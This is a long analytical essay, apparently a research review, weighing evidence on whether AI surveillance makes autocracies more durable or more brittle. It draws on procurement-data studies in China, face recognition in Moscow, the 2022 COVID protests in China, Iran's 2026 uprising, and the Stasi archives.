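The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. Two of the four versions are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other two only at the 10% level. The placebo comparison is also inconclusive. The gap between police AI and other AI is about 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors, short of the two that researchers usually require. This calculation uses the published standard errors and treats the two estimates as independent.

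The amount of AI a prefecture owns, unlike the weather, does not vary by chance. Police who spent heavily on AI may also have recruited more informers or started paying petitioners to go home, and the study would attribute the effects to AI. The study rules out some such explanations, including the career ambitions of local leaders, but it can't fully account for informers because nobody has a complete record of them.

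The study found that AI made unrest less sensitive to the weather, which does not show that AI reduced the total number of protests. In average weather, prefectures with one standard deviation more AI and cameras combined had about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest, presumably because police buy equipment where there is trouble. On the published coefficients, the combination is associated with less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual.

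A few prefectures with frequent unrest may also account for much of the result. Prefectures averaged 2.4 incidents a quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so most had very few and some had very many. Censorship could also have kept some protests out of GDELT, but the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

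Even if the estimate is exactly right, it barely helps us choose between the two camps, because both expect AI to reduce ordinary local unrest. It is better evidence against the third possibility, that AI makes no difference. The data also end in 2020, before police could use large language models, and include no uprising that threatened the government. Beraja and colleagues say they do not take their findings to mean that China's stability is primarily due to AI "(yet)".

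### What a contract can measure

Procurement contracts are the best public record of where AI is in use. There are thousands of them, with dates and places, and the people who signed them were not trying to influence a later study. A contract shows that somebody paid for a system, but not whether it worked or officers used it.

Counting contracts also gives very different purchases equal weight. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people, and it counts the same as a minor upgrade. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provinces, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily watched regions in the world. Researchers could improve the count by weighting contracts by value and looking for later maintenance payments, which suggest that a system is still running.

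Language models will make contracts a worse measure of AI use. A police force can download an open model and run it on computers it already owns, which may leave no AI contract to find. Purchases of computing equipment and job advertisements for analysts might reveal some of this use, though less clearly than an order for face-recognition software.

### Cameras that arrived at different times

Governments rarely install a surveillance system everywhere at once. If the order of installation has little to do with local unrest, researchers can compare changes in places that get the system with changes over the same years in places still without it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that they would have changed in parallel without the system.

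*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) treats China's Golden Shield as a natural experiment. This police programme began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and about 40 of 320 prefectures had completed that phase by 2005. The next phase added street cameras in three waves of pilot counties, which finished in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu argues that the Ministry of Public Security spread the 660 pilots fairly evenly across the provinces to demonstrate the cameras, and finds that past political arrests do not predict which counties it chose.

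After the databases arrived, county spending on public security rose by 3.6% to 11.6% more than elsewhere, depending on the method. Security spending grew by about 29 million yuan more per county, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties, nearly doubling the average of 0.13.

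Xu's explanation is that a ruler who can't identify his most determined opponents has to buy off everyone else, for example with welfare, so that those opponents can't find allies. Once surveillance identifies them, he can arrest them and spend less on the rest. This supports the durable camp's claim that technology can locate hidden opponents. But if Xu is right, the government also gives moderate citizens fewer reasons to support it, which might matter in a crisis that surveillance failed to contain.

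One of Xu's results casts some doubt on the comparison. After the cameras arrived, pilot counties produced 4.7% less grain and about 12% less cotton than the others. Xu uses harvests as a stand-in for government spending on farming. But street cameras have no obvious effect on cotton, and the pilot counties may have been losing farmland to growing cities. If so, the method doesn't account for those changes, which could also have affected arrests.

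By 2017, pilot counties were detaining about as many people as other counties. Xu suggests two possible explanations, which the data can't distinguish. The police may have already arrested most dissidents, which would support the durable view, or people may have learned to hide from surveillance, which would support the brittle one.

*Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) found a similar fading effect on ordinary behaviour, using two Chinese surveillance pilots that coincided with national social surveys. New surveillance made people noticeably more compliant at first, but the effect shrank as they grew used to it and reconsidered the risk of breaking rules. Adding more surveillance did not restore the original effect. Studies that end soon after a rollout may therefore exaggerate how much surveillance protects a regime. The finding may not extend to protest,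 however, because people might stop worrying about small offences while remaining afraid to commit large ones.

Neither study separates AI from other digital surveillance. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, comes closer. It uses image-recognition software to find cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from China. It then links the cameras' locations to 136,330 protests and to city purchases of face recognition. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. Cities with more cameras but no more face recognition did not reliably have fewer protests.

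Cameras did seem to affect protests over very short distances. Protests were rarer within 200 metres of the most heavily watched places, and some seemed to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. A study of individual streets could therefore make cameras appear to prevent protests that had only moved nearby.

This study's result agrees with Beraja and colleagues' finding that cameras need AI to have much effect, and it is based on many more protests. But it is an association, and cities that bought face recognition may have differed in other ways. Both studies also use procurement records, so they share some of the same gaps in data.

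*Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of cameras on crime in China between 2014 and 2019 by comparing cities according to whether camera manufacturers were already based there. A local factory leads a city to install more cameras for reasons other than its crime rate. Crime fell faster in cities with denser camera networks. Researchers could study protests in the same way, by comparing cities according to whether face-recognition firms were already based there. The comparison would be valid only if those firms had no other effect on unrest, which is doubtful because technology firms also bring money and young, educated workers.

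The people who respond to the cameras complicate all these estimates. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) summarises the sociologist Han Zhang's argument that information prevents protests only if local police and neighbourhood workers act on it. An article on the Social Science Research Council's website reports that places with more of these police and workers were much better at stopping complaints from growing into unrest, while more cameras made no such difference. If a city buys AI and hires more neighbourhood workers in the same year, its AI will appear very effective. AI might also make the workers more diligent, since a government can use it to check whether they are patrolling. In that case, controlling for their numbers would not remove the problem, and controlling for their performance would remove part of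 AI's real effect.

### Face recognition in Moscow

The Moscow Times' *Activists Protest Facial Recognition in Moscow* (2020) reports that the city's face-recognition network grew from 1,500 cameras in 2017 to more than 100,000 in early 2020. The police then began to detain some protesters after rallies had ended. After the April 2021 rallies for Alexei Navalny, officers visited some participants days later. In Meduza's *Hard knocks* (2021), a lawyer from OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, says that selecting people at random like this demoralises the public more than beatings and arrests at the protest. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2022) published a count of at least 454 delayed detentions in 2021, 363 of them after the 21 April rally.

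In 2022 the police also used the cameras to stop people before they could protest. Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech* describes a bank employee, Andrey Chernyshov, whom police stopped in a metro station on his way to an anti-war demonstration. Officers told him the system had flagged him for his activism. OVD-Info counted 141 preventive detentions involving face recognition that year, according to Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters*. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and officers had told 28 of them that face recognition was the reason.

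These cases show how police use the technology, but not how many protests it prevented. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* that using face recognition to arrest peaceful protesters could discourage others from protesting. This was a legal judgement about a likely effect, and the court did not measure it. Comparing protests in Moscow before and after 2022 would not isolate the effect either, because the invasion of Ukraine changed both the reasons to protest and the penalties for protesting.

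The cut-off in face-recognition software could provide a better experiment. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and police act on scores above the cut-off. If the cut-off were 0.80, two people photographed at the same rally might score 0.79 and 0.81 because of the camera angle, and only the second would get a visit. If police records or a leak revealed the scores, researchers could check whether people just above the cut-off were less likely to appear at later protests than people just below it. The difference would be the effect of the visit alone, since everyone at the rally would know about the cameras.

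### Exports, outages and shutdowns

The timing of governments' surveillance purchases from abroad might allow a comparison between countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021, most of them found in company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250, ahead of the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but not in the two years before or after. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

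AI imports during unrest were associated with worse elections later. The AI did not necessarily cause the decline, because a government trying to tighten its control might both import AI and rig elections. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, which supports this explanation.

One comparison in the paper offers weak evidence that AI makes autocracies durable. Of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported the least. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 19% of the time. The comparison also counts a regime as surviving if another autocracy replaces it, and it includes weak democracies, some of which may have consolidated without any regime falling.

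A supplier's decision to restrict AI sales would make a better natural experiment than a government's decision to buy, because a country might then lose access for reasons unrelated to its own politics. Microsoft, IBM and Google have all restricted some AI sales. A country that relied on one of them could probably turn to a Chinese supplier, so researchers would have to confirm that it had not found a replacement.

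Accidental outages are attractive for the same reason. A fire in a data centre or a failed software update can switch off a city's face recognition on a day nobody chose. Outages might also show how the technology suppresses protest. If people don't know about the failure, they will be just as afraid, so any increase in protests must come from the police losing their ability to find organisers. If protests increase only after news of the failure spreads, fear of the technology had been keeping people from protesting.

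Outages are usually too short to reveal much, though. Freedom House counted 5,343 acts of dissent in China in 2025, or about 0.3 per prefecture per week. If AI normally prevented a quarter of protests, a failure would raise the rate to 0.4. Researchers would need roughly 260 weeks of outages, added up across prefectures, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Police also have strong reasons to keep such failures secret.

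Internet shutdowns are easier to observe but much worse as experiments. Governments usually order them because of unrest, so protests before and after a shutdown would differ anyway. A shutdown also stops protesters from contacting one another and the state from monitoring them online, so if protests then fall, we can't tell how much the monitoring had mattered. Accidental cable breaks would at least not be timed to unrest.

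### A test using a national shock

Most of these studies cover ordinary times, about which the two camps agree. A test that could distinguish between their views would compare cities with different amounts of AI after a sudden nationwide shock, such as an unpopular policy or a banking crisis. A local disaster would be less useful because it affects one city at a time. Xu has studied one, the Tianjin explosion of 2015, and concludes that surveillance reduced political participation, according to Rutgers University's *China Calendar* (2022).

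The table uses invented numbers to show what researchers might find. Each figure is the share of cities with at least one protest of more than 1,000 people.

| Cities | Calm quarter | Quarter of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Little police AI | 4% | 40% |
| Much police AI, if AI makes autocracies durable | 2% | 15% |
| Much police AI, if AI makes them brittle | 2% | 45% |
| Much police AI, if AI makes no difference | 4% | 40% |

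Researchers would have to measure how much AI each city has before the shock, perhaps a year earlier, because police will buy more once protests begin. They would also need to record how badly the shock hit each city. If rich cities had both more AI and more bank deposits, a banking crisis would anger more people there, and AI would seem to have failed. Besides the size of protests, researchers should record how quickly the same demand spread from city to city and how much force police used to stop it, since a city may have stayed quiet because police shot the first marchers rather than because surveillance worked.

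The best comparison would be among cities that had all ordered similar systems, but where only some had them running when the shock came and the others were still waiting for delivery. Because all of these cities wanted the technology, they would probably be more alike than buyers and non-buyers. Delays caused by a supplier would be more useful than delays caused by a disorganised police force, which would probably handle protests badly with or without AI.

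Protests in one city also affect protests in others. If police in Beijing and Shanghai use AI to stop the first marches, people elsewhere may have nothing to copy, so cities without AI may stay quiet too. A comparison between cities with and without AI would then find little difference, even though AI had suppressed protest nationwide. Organisers might instead avoid closely watched cities and protest in others, which would make AI look more effective than it was. Researchers could look for both problems by checking whether cities without AI behaved differently when their neighbours had it. They would also need to study more than one shock, because protests might spread differently in another crisis.

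Even a good comparison of cities would miss part of the brittle camp's argument. That camp expects AI to mislead national leaders, who may then choose a policy that angers people everywhere. Because the policy would increase protests in every city, its effect would not show up in a comparison between them. A study could therefore find that police AI halved protests during a crisis without detecting that bad information from AI had helped cause the crisis.

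## What did the crises in China and Iran show?

China and Iran, two autocracies with modern surveillance, have recently been through the kind of severe shock that the two camps disagree about. Protests against China's COVID restrictions broke out in many cities in November 2022, and an uprising reached every province of Iran in the winter of 2025–26. These crises can't isolate AI's effect, because there is no otherwise identical country without AI to compare either one with, but they can still be evidence against some versions of each view.

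### China's retreat from zero-COVID

Anastasopoulos and Lian write that China's Health Code sent people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, depositors whose savings were frozen at Henan banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Officials turned 1,317 depositors' codes red, for which the city later punished five officials. The red codes only delayed the protest. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside the central bank's local branch, where men in plain clothes beat them. Within days, regulators started repaying the smaller accounts. The state knew who the depositors were and could stop them from travelling, but it still ended up using force and money.

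The national protests were harder to prevent because nobody had a list of likely participants. Carrozza and colleagues describe a movement that grew over months despite heavy censorship. In October a protester hung banners attacking the leadership on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In late November ten people died in a fire in Urumqi, and many Chinese people blamed lockdown barriers for trapping them. Crowds then gathered in several cities, some holding blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no forbidden words to search for. Carrozza and colleagues add that a post can spread widely in the hours before censors reach it, and that people can infer from its deletion that something important has happened.

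Surveillance was more useful to the state after the protests. The authorities detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed public discussion of the protests. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that police had traced participants through phone data and face recognition. This fits Anastasopoulos and Lian's distinction between confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects and picking out dangerous people from millions with no record. Anyone who had stood in the crowd with a phone was now a suspect whose identity the police could confirm.

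Either the tracing or a change in policy could have ended the protests. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the start of the pandemic, which removed the protesters' main grievance. The two measures came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

### A late correction or a successful retreat?

On one reading, the reversal was a large policy error that the government corrected much too late. It lifted most restrictions in winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) used university obituaries and internet searches to estimate about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the following two months. Some of those people would have died under any reopening, but the government could probably have saved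 many of them by vaccinating more old people first.

The competing interpretation is that the regime was flexible enough to survive. It gave up a policy that its leader had defended for nearly three years, and state media went from declaring a "people's war" against the virus to advising people to look after themselves. No rival group took power, and no protesters are known to have died. The government had also started to relax some rules on 11 November, two weeks before the largest protests, so those protests were not the only reason for the change.

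Both readings can be right, because one is about the quality of the government's decisions and the other is about its hold on power. The first supports the brittle camp's prediction about policy errors, and the second mildly supports the durable camp's prediction about collapse.

The brittle camp's argument requires that bad information caused the error, which is less clear. The government published the vaccination figures, so the leaders could have known how vulnerable old people were. They may not have known how angry the public was, but the protests over the preceding months were a warning. A leader who has staked his reputation on a policy may also keep it despite accurate reports. Without evidence of what officials told Xi that autumn, we can't say how much of the delay was due to ignorance.

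### Cameras and headscarves in Iran

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in custody after police arrested her under this law, and protests under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" spread across the country. The state suppressed the protests and then turned to technology to enforce the dress code.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes drones used to watch for uncovered women in Tehran and southern Iran from April 2024. A Tehran university reportedly installed face-recognition software at its entrance that month. The police also had a phone app called Nazer. A police officer or an approved member of the public who sees an uncovered woman in a car can enter the number plate, place and time. The app then alerts the police and texts the car's owner a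 warning that the police may impound the car if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024 an update extended the app to cover women in taxis, in ambulances and on public transport.

A year later the system was larger and still made obvious mistakes. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) reports plans for 15,000 more cameras in Tehran by March 2026. In the city of Isfahan, the authorities reportedly combined cameras with card readers and devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby phones. An official in Isfahan province claimed that more than 97,500 public warnings had been issued over the 2025 New Year holiday. In May 2025, one woman received a text message saying that the police had identified her for the fifth time and that she had 48 hours to arrange for her car to be impounded. Iranian media reported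 that some women had received warnings on days they had not left home.

Many women kept appearing in public without a headscarf. In December 2024 the state suspended a harsher dress-code law that would have allowed prison sentences of up to ten years, and it had still not put the law into force in early 2026. The cameras may have frightened some women into complying, but nobody knows how many more would have gone uncovered without them.

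The state had more trouble punishing women than identifying them. It could find the same woman five times, but it couldn't easily punish everyone who broke the rule, and each uncovered woman made it safer for the next to join her. The women were also making their discontent public, and a government that fined and threatened thousands of them could hardly have believed that they supported its policy.

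These tools made modest use of AI. Nazer depends on people typing in what they have seen, and UN investigators describe the use of AI to recognise women on the street only as "reported". Drones and cameras that look for uncovered hair were not designed to predict a national uprising, and this one began over the economy.

### The uprising of January 2026

Protests over living conditions in Iran began on 28 December 2025 and quickly spread to all 31 provinces. Protesters soon also demanded a change of national leadership. President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called on officials to listen. On 3 January the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that protest was justified but that rioters should be "put in their place".

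On the evening of 8 January, eleven days after the protests began, the government cut off internet, mobile and landline service. Millions of people were in the streets, and the killing increased sharply soon after. The next day, according to the UN investigators, Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses in and near Tehran described forces firing on crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. One hospital received more than 200 injured people in an hour.

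The shutdown stopped people from organising and from learning what was happening in other cities, but it would also have cut the state off from the posts, messages and phone signals that surveillance systems use. A government that expected those systems to identify the organisers would have had a reason to leave the network running. Iran's rulers evidently thought stopping communication was more urgent than monitoring it.

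There is no reliable death toll. The state refused to let UN investigators into the country, and families reported being pressured to stay silent or to say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives.

| Who gave the figure | When | Deaths | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an Iranian state body | 21 January 2026 | 3,117 | An unknown number of security personnel, and 690 people it called "rioters" |
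| Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a US-based monitor | 23 February 2026 | More than 7,000 | Up to 6,500 protesters and at least 200 security personnel |
| Anastasopoulos and Lian | April 2026 | Possibly more than 30,000 | Not specified |

The official figure is probably too low. A forensic doctor said on state television that more than 900 bodies had reached one morgue south of Tehran between 8 and 11 January. If nearly all of them were people killed in the protests, that morgue alone received almost 30% of the official national total, although security forces killed people in every province. The highest figure is the least certain, because Anastasopoulos and Lian don't say who counted the deaths. HRANA's estimate seems the safest to use, as a minimum.

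UN investigators later found that at least 221 children had died and tens of thousands of people had been detained, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). By September the state had executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests. The investigators concluded that many of the state's actions were crimes against humanity.

Human beings did the shooting in Iran. The UN investigators name the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij militia, special police units and plainclothes agents, and Anastasopoulos and Lian add foreign Shia militias. The crackdown therefore did not test the durable camp's most extreme scenario, in which a ruler no longer needs people willing to fire on a crowd. Enough of the existing forces obeyed. In explaining why the Islamic Republic had not fallen, Radio Farda, the Persian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio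 Liberty, noted that discontent had repeatedly exceeded the government's ability to persuade people, but that this had not coincided with a split at the top or a breakdown of the forces that carry out repression.

### War and the regime's position in late 2026

On 28 February 2026, about seven weeks after the worst killings, Israel and the United States began new airstrikes on Iran. The strikes killed Ali Khamenei and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became Supreme Leader a week later.

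The succession kept the regime in place, but it was unclear who was governing. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported in July that Mojtaba Khamenei had not even sent a written message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who were making the decisions.

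By December the new leader seemed stronger. Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, argues that the leader is consolidating power, although he still hasn't appeared in public and communicates in writing or through deputies. In August he chose Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the national security council. Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and an American naval blockade was limiting its oil exports.

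The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian regime collapse unlikely during war even amid food shortage, expert says* reports the views of Danny Citrinowicz, a researcher at an Israeli security institute. In late November he saw signs of food shortages, perhaps for the first time, but did not expect Iranians to take to the streets while the military threat lasted. If they did, he said, "they will simply be slaughtered", as in January. He thinks the real test will come when the threat has passed. Protests had begun again in mid-November, so some Iranians were willing to protest despite the danger.

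The war makes it very hard to learn anything about AI from the regime's survival after February. Foreign bombing may have discouraged protest or rallied some people behind the government, and it killed leaders whom no domestic surveillance system could have protected. *Survival Is Not Strength* (Mina, 2026) distinguishes the regime's survival from whether it has become stronger or more legitimate.

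Even the judgment that Iran's regime survived is provisional. Under the coding rules of Geddes and colleagues, a son replacing his father within the same ruling group counts as a change of leader, not of regime. But if researchers later find that the clerics lost control of policy to the Revolutionary Guards in 2026, they might record the end of one regime and the start of another.

### How the two crises score

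The table compares both crises with the two camps' predictions. It leaves out purges because a foreign strike, rather than the ruler, removed Iran's top leaders, and the second purge of Chinese generals began only after the protests.

| Prediction about | China, 2022 | Iran, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protest size and spread | Several cities within days; favours the brittle view | All provinces, millions of people; favours the brittle view |
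| Hidden discontent | Partly visible for months; unclear | Largely in the open since 2022; favours neither |
| Policy errors | Late and abrupt correction; favours the brittle view | An economic crisis with many causes; favours neither |
| State forecasts | No records available | No records available |
| Violence needed to survive | No known deaths among protesters; favours the durable view | Thousands of deaths; counts against the durable view |
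| Collapse | Regime survived; slightly favours the durable view | Regime survived; slightly favours the durable view |

The crises count most against the version of the durable view that says today's surveillance can already stop discontent from becoming a national movement. China is the stronger counterexample because it had some of the most advanced tools in the world. The crises don't rule out a more modest version, that surveillance doesn't prevent the first crowds but helps police find the people in them and discourage a second attempt. They also leave Amodei's argument largely intact, because it concerns much more capable systems than either government had.

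Neither regime fell, which is a problem for the view that AI makes autocracies brittle. Iran's rulers faced an uprising in every province and kept control of the country for as long as their forces were willing to kill.

Iran is also a poor example of a government that couldn't see discontent because of AI. Its rulers had seen mass protests in 2022 and open defiance ever since. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, a ruler who can see discontent mobilises his forces and survives. Iran's rulers did so too, although the model doesn't capture how many people died. Better evidence that AI makes autocracies brittle would be an uprising in a country whose government had believed its people were quiet and content until that week.

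### Regimes that fell with little AI

Two other autocracies collapsed in 2024, and neither is known to have relied much on AI. In Bangladesh, student protests over a quota for government jobs grew into a revolt against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. Her government shut down the internet, imposed a curfew and shot protesters. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. Reuters reported that on the night of 4 August the generals decided soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled the next day.

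The Assad family had ruled Syria for more than five decades. After 2011 Bashar al-Assad survived an uprising and a civil war through mass violence, with help from Russia and Iran, and from 2020 the front lines hardly moved. On 27 November 2024 rebels began an offensive in the north. Assad's badly paid soldiers deserted or retreated, his allies were busy with other wars, and he lost power on 8 December.

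Comparing these three countries gives only weak evidence that AI saved Iran's regime. If AI made no difference and exactly one of the three regimes was going to survive, there would still be a one in three chance that it was the one with the most AI. The choice of cases also matters, because many autocracies have survived revolts without AI, including Syria's after 2011.

In November 2019, before Iran used cameras and apps to enforce the dress code on a large scale, protests broke out over fuel prices. The government shut down most of the internet for about a week and shot protesters. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths, and Reuters, citing Iranian officials, reported about 1,500. The government responded in much the same way in January 2026 but killed far more people, which suggests that its newer technology had not enabled it to survive with less violence.

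The security forces' willingness to keep shooting explains the different outcomes in Iran and Bangladesh better than AI does. In Bangladesh, the killings brought out more protesters and the army then refused to continue, whereas Iran's forces obeyed for long enough to clear the streets. Relative to population, even Iran's official death toll is about four times the UN's highest estimate for Bangladesh, and HRANA's count is about nine times that estimate.

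Syria shows that an early score can be misleading. In 2023 a researcher would have recorded that Assad's regime had survived a mass uprising through extreme violence, as Iran's appears to have done today. Assad's regime then fell in eleven days. A regime can collapse suddenly after years of apparent stability whether or not it uses AI, so a similar collapse in a heavily surveilled country would not by itself show that AI had made the regime brittle.

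### How much Iran's weak AI limits the lesson

An uprising in a country with weak AI is little evidence of what strong AI would do. We can work out how much to discount it using the invented numbers from earlier for a nationwide protest that the state failed to prevent. Such a protest had a probability of 0.1 under the durable view and 0.3 under the brittle view, so it lowered the probability of the durable view from 50% to 25%.

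Those numbers assume that the country's AI was good enough for the durable view to apply. If it wasn't, the durable view gives no reason to expect fewer protests, and its probability should also be 0.3. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that Iran's AI was good enough. Then the probability of the uprising under the durable view is

(0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.26

which is almost the same as the 0.3 under the brittle view. The uprising then lowers the chance of the durable view only from 50% to 46%.

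China's AI systems were much better than Iran's. If there is an 80% chance that they were good enough, the 2022 protests lower the probability of the durable view from 50% to about 32%, even though the protests were far smaller than Iran's and the state put them down without known deaths. The possibility that Iran's AI was too weak also makes the uprising there weaker evidence for the brittle view. If the AI was too weak to protect the regime, it was probably also too weak to have misled it, and the uprising would have looked much the same without AI.

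## Why can some tests be settled only after the fact?

The verdicts on China and Iran are provisional because neither regime has fallen or opened its files. Until then, outsiders have to judge each government mainly by what people do and say in public, and such judgements have a poor record. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) describes a CIA study from September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, that found Iran to be an island of stability and his position very secure.

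### Why revolutions surprise even revolutionaries

Like the CIA, revolutionary leaders and diplomats have failed to foresee revolutions. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder in the capital, "but nothing serious".

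Kuran's explanation is that people hide both their views and the point at which they would join a protest. Secret police can find the people who already oppose the government, but they have a much harder time finding out how many quiet people would join them once that looked safe.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies this to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In early 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans on his behalf whether, a year earlier, they had expected the revolution. About three-quarters said it had totally surprised them, and only 5% said they had expected it. Some experts misjudged events too. A contributor to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2016) remembers the historian Arno Mayer assuring his students throughout autumn 1989 that, whatever else happened, Germany would not reunify.

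Kuran (1995), in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*, argues that revolutions will continue to surprise people. He would be wrong if forecasters began to predict revolutions and their dates more often than chance would allow. But he does not think every change of regime is a surprise, since long civil wars reveal a country's conflicts gradually. He also chose his early cases because they had surprised people, so we can't use them to estimate how often revolutions are surprising.

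If Amodei is right that AI can infer views people never express, rulers may stop being surprised by those views while everyone else still is. Outsiders could confirm this only by reading the rulers' files.

### Why the collapse looks inevitable afterwards

After a revolution, it is prudent to appear to have supported it all along, so Kuran expects people to exaggerate what they did for the cause and to claim that they lost faith in the old regime earlier than they did. Interviews conducted after the regime falls will therefore overstate how much discontent there was before.

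Historians are also prone to error, because evidence that fits the outcome is easier to notice. Some explain the Russian Revolution by the many strikes in the decades before it, but Kuran points out that there were far fewer strikes in the last of those decades than in the one before. Others blame Iran's revolution on disappointment over falling oil revenue, but economic shocks also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil and India in the 1970s, and none of them had a revolution. People also expect large events to have large causes, so they overlook accidents and rulers' blunders. In experiments, people who knew an outcome overestimated how foreseeable it had been. Training reduced the error but did not remove it.

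This makes surveys taken after a revolution hard to interpret. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp concludes from surveys in 1990 that East German protesters had overestimated their chance of changing the regime. The protesters may have been unusually confident, which would help explain why they protested when others stayed home. But they answered the surveys after they had won, so they may have remembered more confidence than they had felt at the time.

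Deleted complaints and frightened officials exist even in autocracies that survive, so finding them after a heavily surveilled autocracy falls would not show that they caused the collapse, though in hindsight they would seem to. Kuran admires Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution because it relies almost entirely on documents from before 1789. Anyone explaining the fall of an AI autocracy should likewise rely on documents from before the fall, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

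### What the communist archives added

A huge number of East Germany's documents survived. In June 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, estimated that the opposition had about 160 groups and 2,500 people, with a "hard core" of about 60 (*Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, German History in Documents and Images, 1989). The Stasi could name the leaders, but its count left out sympathisers, and a mass movement formed within months.

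Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, introduces a selection of the secret reports the Stasi wrote for East Germany's leaders in autumn 1989, and concludes that poor information from the secret police does not explain the leaders' failure to respond. The Stasi had placed informers in all the new opposition groups and often tapped their leaders' phones. By September it was reporting that ruling-party members hardly differed from anyone else in their views. It wrote 239 domestic reports for the leadership in 1989. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of them before his colleagues removed him in October, and handwritten marks show that he looked at them. Yet the minutes of only one meeting of the Politburo, the party's top committee, refer directly to any of these reports.

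Popplewell (1992), in *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989*, comes close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that the Stasi failed to predict the revolution adequately and that its distorted picture of society encouraged the party to resist reform. He quotes a former Stasi analyst who complained that each level condensed the reports from below, so headquarters no longer received the original information. Münkel has the stronger evidence because she edited the full set of 1989 reports, while Popplewell wrote soon after the first files came out.

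They disagree partly about what counts as knowing. The Stasi knew who the opposition were, what they planned and how fast the public mood was worsening. But Münkel also notes that when the demonstrations were at their largest, the Stasi's reports covered the slogans and demands without discussing what such crowds meant for the party's hold on power. On 10 October the head of its analysis unit kept a long report on the demonstrations in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg from going to the Politburo. That summer, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of the files, the leaders had still believed East Germany was an island of stability, much as the CIA had believed of Iran.

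### Why knowing was not enough

The political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has worked in the archives of several communist states, thinks their rulers saw the revolutions of 1989 coming. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), he says they knew they were losing popularity very fast but could not act on it. By the 1980s Bulgaria's government had excellent information, but its economy was failing and it could not afford to buy off the discontented. People had lost so much of their fear that arresting a few would no longer have worked, and the state lacked the means to repress everyone.

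Citizens sent the government fewer complaints as the end approached, though Dimitrov had expected more. Officials understood this as a loss of trust, because people complain to a government they think might help them. He finds that complaints and protests tend to move in opposite directions. A modern autocracy that starts receiving few complaints may therefore be less secure than its dashboards make it appear.

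A well-informed regime that still fell counts equally against the simple claim that AI will save autocracies by showing rulers what people think and the simple claim that autocracies fall because their rulers can't see discontent. More specific versions of both views survive. Obedient machines might have given Bulgaria the capacity for repression it lacked, and better software would not have helped Honecker much if he and his colleagues ignored or misread their reports.

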